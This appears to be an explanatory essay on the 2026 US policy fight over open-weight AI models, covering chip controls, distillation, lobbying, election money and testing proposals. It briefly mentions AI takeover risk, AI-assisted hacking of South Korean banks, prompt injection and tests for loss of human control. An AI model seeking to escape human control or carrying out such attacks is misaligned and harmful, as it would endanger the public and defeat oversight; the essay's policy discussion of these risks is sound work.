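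The committees published their report on 20 November after a seven-month investigation that included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They found that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely, though much of that use is hard to trace. The models are cheap and adaptable, and American developers offer no competitive open alternative at the same price. The committees first recommend building such an alternative. They also recommend finding out where Chinese models are running and penalizing companies that extract abilities from American models.

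On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted remote access to advanced American chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Chinese companies had been able to rent these chips in foreign data centres. Data centres abroad that serve companies in China and several other countries must now identify their end users. Selling chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, requires additional licences.

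American companies acted against distillation too. Zhou reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, stopped users from editing the record of a conversation to draw out a model's reasoning, and began charging for some malicious requests even when they produced nothing usable. Anthropic says this cut extractable reasoning text by 90% to 99%. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* says Chinese developers face a dire future because the U.S. government and their American rivals are putting pressure on them at the same time.

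Chips and distillation could affect the supply of strong open models more than any release rule has so far, because the best ones come from China. Supporters of restriction would gain time if Chinese models fell further behind. Supporters of open release would lose some of their best research material, unless American companies replaced it.

Lobbying has continued. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

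### Should safety advocates stay out of it?

Alexander thinks they should mostly stay out. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that people react to disasters more readily than they prepare for them, so campaigning for early action is thankless and uses up political capital, the goodwill and influence a movement needs for its next request. He therefore wants to use it only where waiting for the first sign of trouble would mean acting too late.

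By this test, the risk of an AI takeover justifies early campaigning, because a takeover might come without warning and researchers might need years to prepare. Criminal hacking does not, because Alexander expects it to cause billions of dollars in damage and governments to respond long before society collapses. He also considers the coalition for open weights too strong and too sure of itself to beat before that damage occurs. He thinks fighting it now would use up all of the movement's political capital and still fail.

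He wants safety advocates to say publicly what they expect to happen and then take no action. They could still support a good policy that happened to hurt open models, as long as they admitted it would. He also thinks supporters of open release deserve a chance to prove him wrong, because open weights could help people stay free.

The strongest counterargument, as Alexander acknowledges, is that there may be no small biological attack to serve as a warning. Suppose people attempt such attacks at random, on average once every two years. The chance of seeing none in *t* years is then e^(−*t*/2). That chance is about 8% if AI takes five years to go from doubling attackers' effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold, and about 69% if AI takes nine months.

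Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. With four attempts a year, the chance of no warning in nine months falls to about 5%. He also expects hacking alone to alarm people enough. The second reply is less convincing, because a government frightened by hacking might pay for better computer security and do nothing about biology.

An early test of his theory came in late September and early October 2026, when someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee, which calls the attacks an early warning, says the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Two months later, the United States still had no general rule against publishing dangerous weights. But the banks were not American and nobody died, so this may not be the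 kind of shock Alexander has in mind.

Staying neutral also has drawbacks. Alexander admits that some supporters of open weights already suspect AI safety advocates of leading the other side, so silence may not earn much goodwill. It also leaves China hawks and closed AI companies to write the rules, and they may care more about where a model comes from than what it can do. Advocates could reduce that problem by drafting legislation now and holding it until there is demand. Mowshowitz endorses policy advocate Dave Kasten's related suggestion that people in AI policy prepare a checklist for a crisis, as they might have done for Covid in February 2020.

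### Money in elections

Wealthy donors have set up rival political committees to influence AI policy. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. It campaigns for a single national law in place of stricter state laws. Meta put about $65 million into its own committees for state elections.

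On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group aimed to raise $50 million to $75 million. These sums are mostly donations and predate most of the year's primaries, so they do not show what either side finally spent on the November elections.

The best-known early contest was a Democratic primary in New York. By February, Leading the Future's network had spent about $1.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's AI safety law. A committee linked to Public First Action spent $450,000 to support him. The advertisements against Bores did not mention open weights and instead attacked his former job at the software company Palantir and Palantir's work for immigration enforcement.

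Open weights were not prominent in the committees' stated aims either. In announcing its donation, Anthropic emphasised transparency, chip exports and protection against AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. A candidate's position on state regulation is therefore a better guide to which committee will support them than their position on open weights.

These committees have still made cooperation harder. Mowshowitz accuses Leading the Future of using fake identities online and funding a news site run by bots. Its leaders told Politico Magazine that they were the underdog against a much larger network of non-profits, committees and media outlets. Each side thinks the other is richer and better organised, which makes compromise look like giving in.

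### Where will the thresholds move?

Supporters of open release often oppose a bill even when they accept that it would not affect today's models. The first analysis of the FRONTIER Act that Mowshowitz saw found that it would not kill open source, but called it an awful bill because a regulator could move the thresholds. He expects the same reaction to the AI Kill Switch Act. By his count, that bill exempts open models in three separate ways, but a later amendment could remove the exemptions, and then nobody who had published weights could comply.

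Mowshowitz answers that a hostile government could already impose something close to a ban without the new law. The plans reported in July support him, since officials thought existing powers would let them do much of this. But the plans also show that the fear is reasonable, because some officials did want to use those powers.

Congress could write the thresholds into law and require a new vote to change them. That would reassure open developers, but the thresholds would soon be out of date, as SB 1047's would probably have been for Kimi K3. A regulator could keep them up to date, but open developers distrust that power. As a compromise, Congress could let the regulator change the tests for a listed danger, such as help with biological weapons, but not add new dangers to the list.

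### Arguments about different models

The two sides also often talk about different models, as they did in the dispute over the SecureBio study. Even if a critic is right that today's models are harmless, that doesn't answer a warning about future ones.

The July letter calls for protections tied to harms that have already been demonstrated. Amodei's worry about biology involves models that do not exist yet, so nobody can demonstrate their harm. Pre-release testing would partly resolve this difference, because it can show a dangerous ability before anyone uses it.

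Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser, thinks the facts have changed since 2024. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that people are repeating the argument over SB 1047 even though many of the risks the bill addressed are now happening. Ball was referring partly to the July break-in at Hugging Face. But the OpenAI models involved were closed, so the incident is better evidence for testing powerful models than for restricting open ones.

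Mowshowitz also quotes the policy researcher Anton Leicht, who sees the July letter as resistance to an agenda that mostly does not exist, since nobody is trying to ban open source. Leicht expects governments to refuse to let certain dangers spread, however today's debate ends. Supporters of open release could agree with him about such dangers and still dispute that any particular model poses them.

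### Awkward allies

Each side's commercial allies give its opponents a reason to doubt its motives. An anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban. Brockman told Axios he had not discussed banning Chinese open models with the administration. The accusation is hard to check because it names no company and includes unidentified "allies".

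EleutherAI and Goodfire have a similar problem on the other side. They signed the July letter beside Nvidia, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz, whose interests are very different from theirs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who led the campaign for the letter, resigned in November. Tang links his resignation to scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. This makes the letter easier to dismiss, though it has no bearing on whether open weights help safety research.

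The alliances also shift from issue to issue. Four days after the July letter, employees of leading AI companies published a separate one, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. By Willison's count, 1,324 people signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* takes it as a sign that other laboratories increasingly share Anthropic's main concern. OpenAI had joined Anthropic's critics on open weights just a few days before its staff joined Anthropic on pacing. The two letters are compatible because slowing frontier development does not require anyone to keep older models private.

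### Attempts at common ground

The most sustained attempt to bring the two subjects together was the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held it in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, less than two months after the SB 1047 veto. More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists took part after six weeks of preparation in working groups.

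They produced a research agenda, a map of the tools that developers need to deploy open models safely, and a plan for improving content filters, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. They found too few safety tests for languages other than English and for images and sound. They also found weak defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. Their recommendations fed into the AI summit in Paris the following February.

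Participants in the convening concluded that openness can improve safety, but they did not try to agree on when a model would be too dangerous to publish, the question that most divides the AI safety community. They made progress on accidents and ordinary abuse, and much of their work helps people who want to use an open model responsibly. For example, a hospital can make its chatbot safer by installing a good filter, but an attacker with the same weights can leave the filter out.

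Defensive tools are another area of agreement. Nvidia and other American companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to develop tools for defenders. Mowshowitz criticises Nvidia's motives at length, but calls the alliance a good idea. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes making safer open-weight models a national priority, so that the world does not depend on Chinese ones. The proposal could attract people who want better safeguards and people who want more open models. It would also attract companies seeking subsidies, and Mowshowitz fears that public money would go to stronger open models without making them safer.

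Testing before release has the widest support. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models for dangers involving computer security, biological weapons and loss of human control, and making access to the American market depend on the results. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also puts testing first and restriction last. Sam Altman has said he is open to mandatory testing before release, but that getting the right version "matters a lot".

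People who support testing still disagree about what should happen when an open model fails. Market access is a strong incentive for a company that wants American customers, and it might persuade Moonshot to delay a release or remove a dangerous ability. But if a developer published a model that had failed the test, criminals could still download it. To prevent that, governments would need the power to block publication, including in China, and many of the letter's signatories would see that power as the ban they had organised to prevent.
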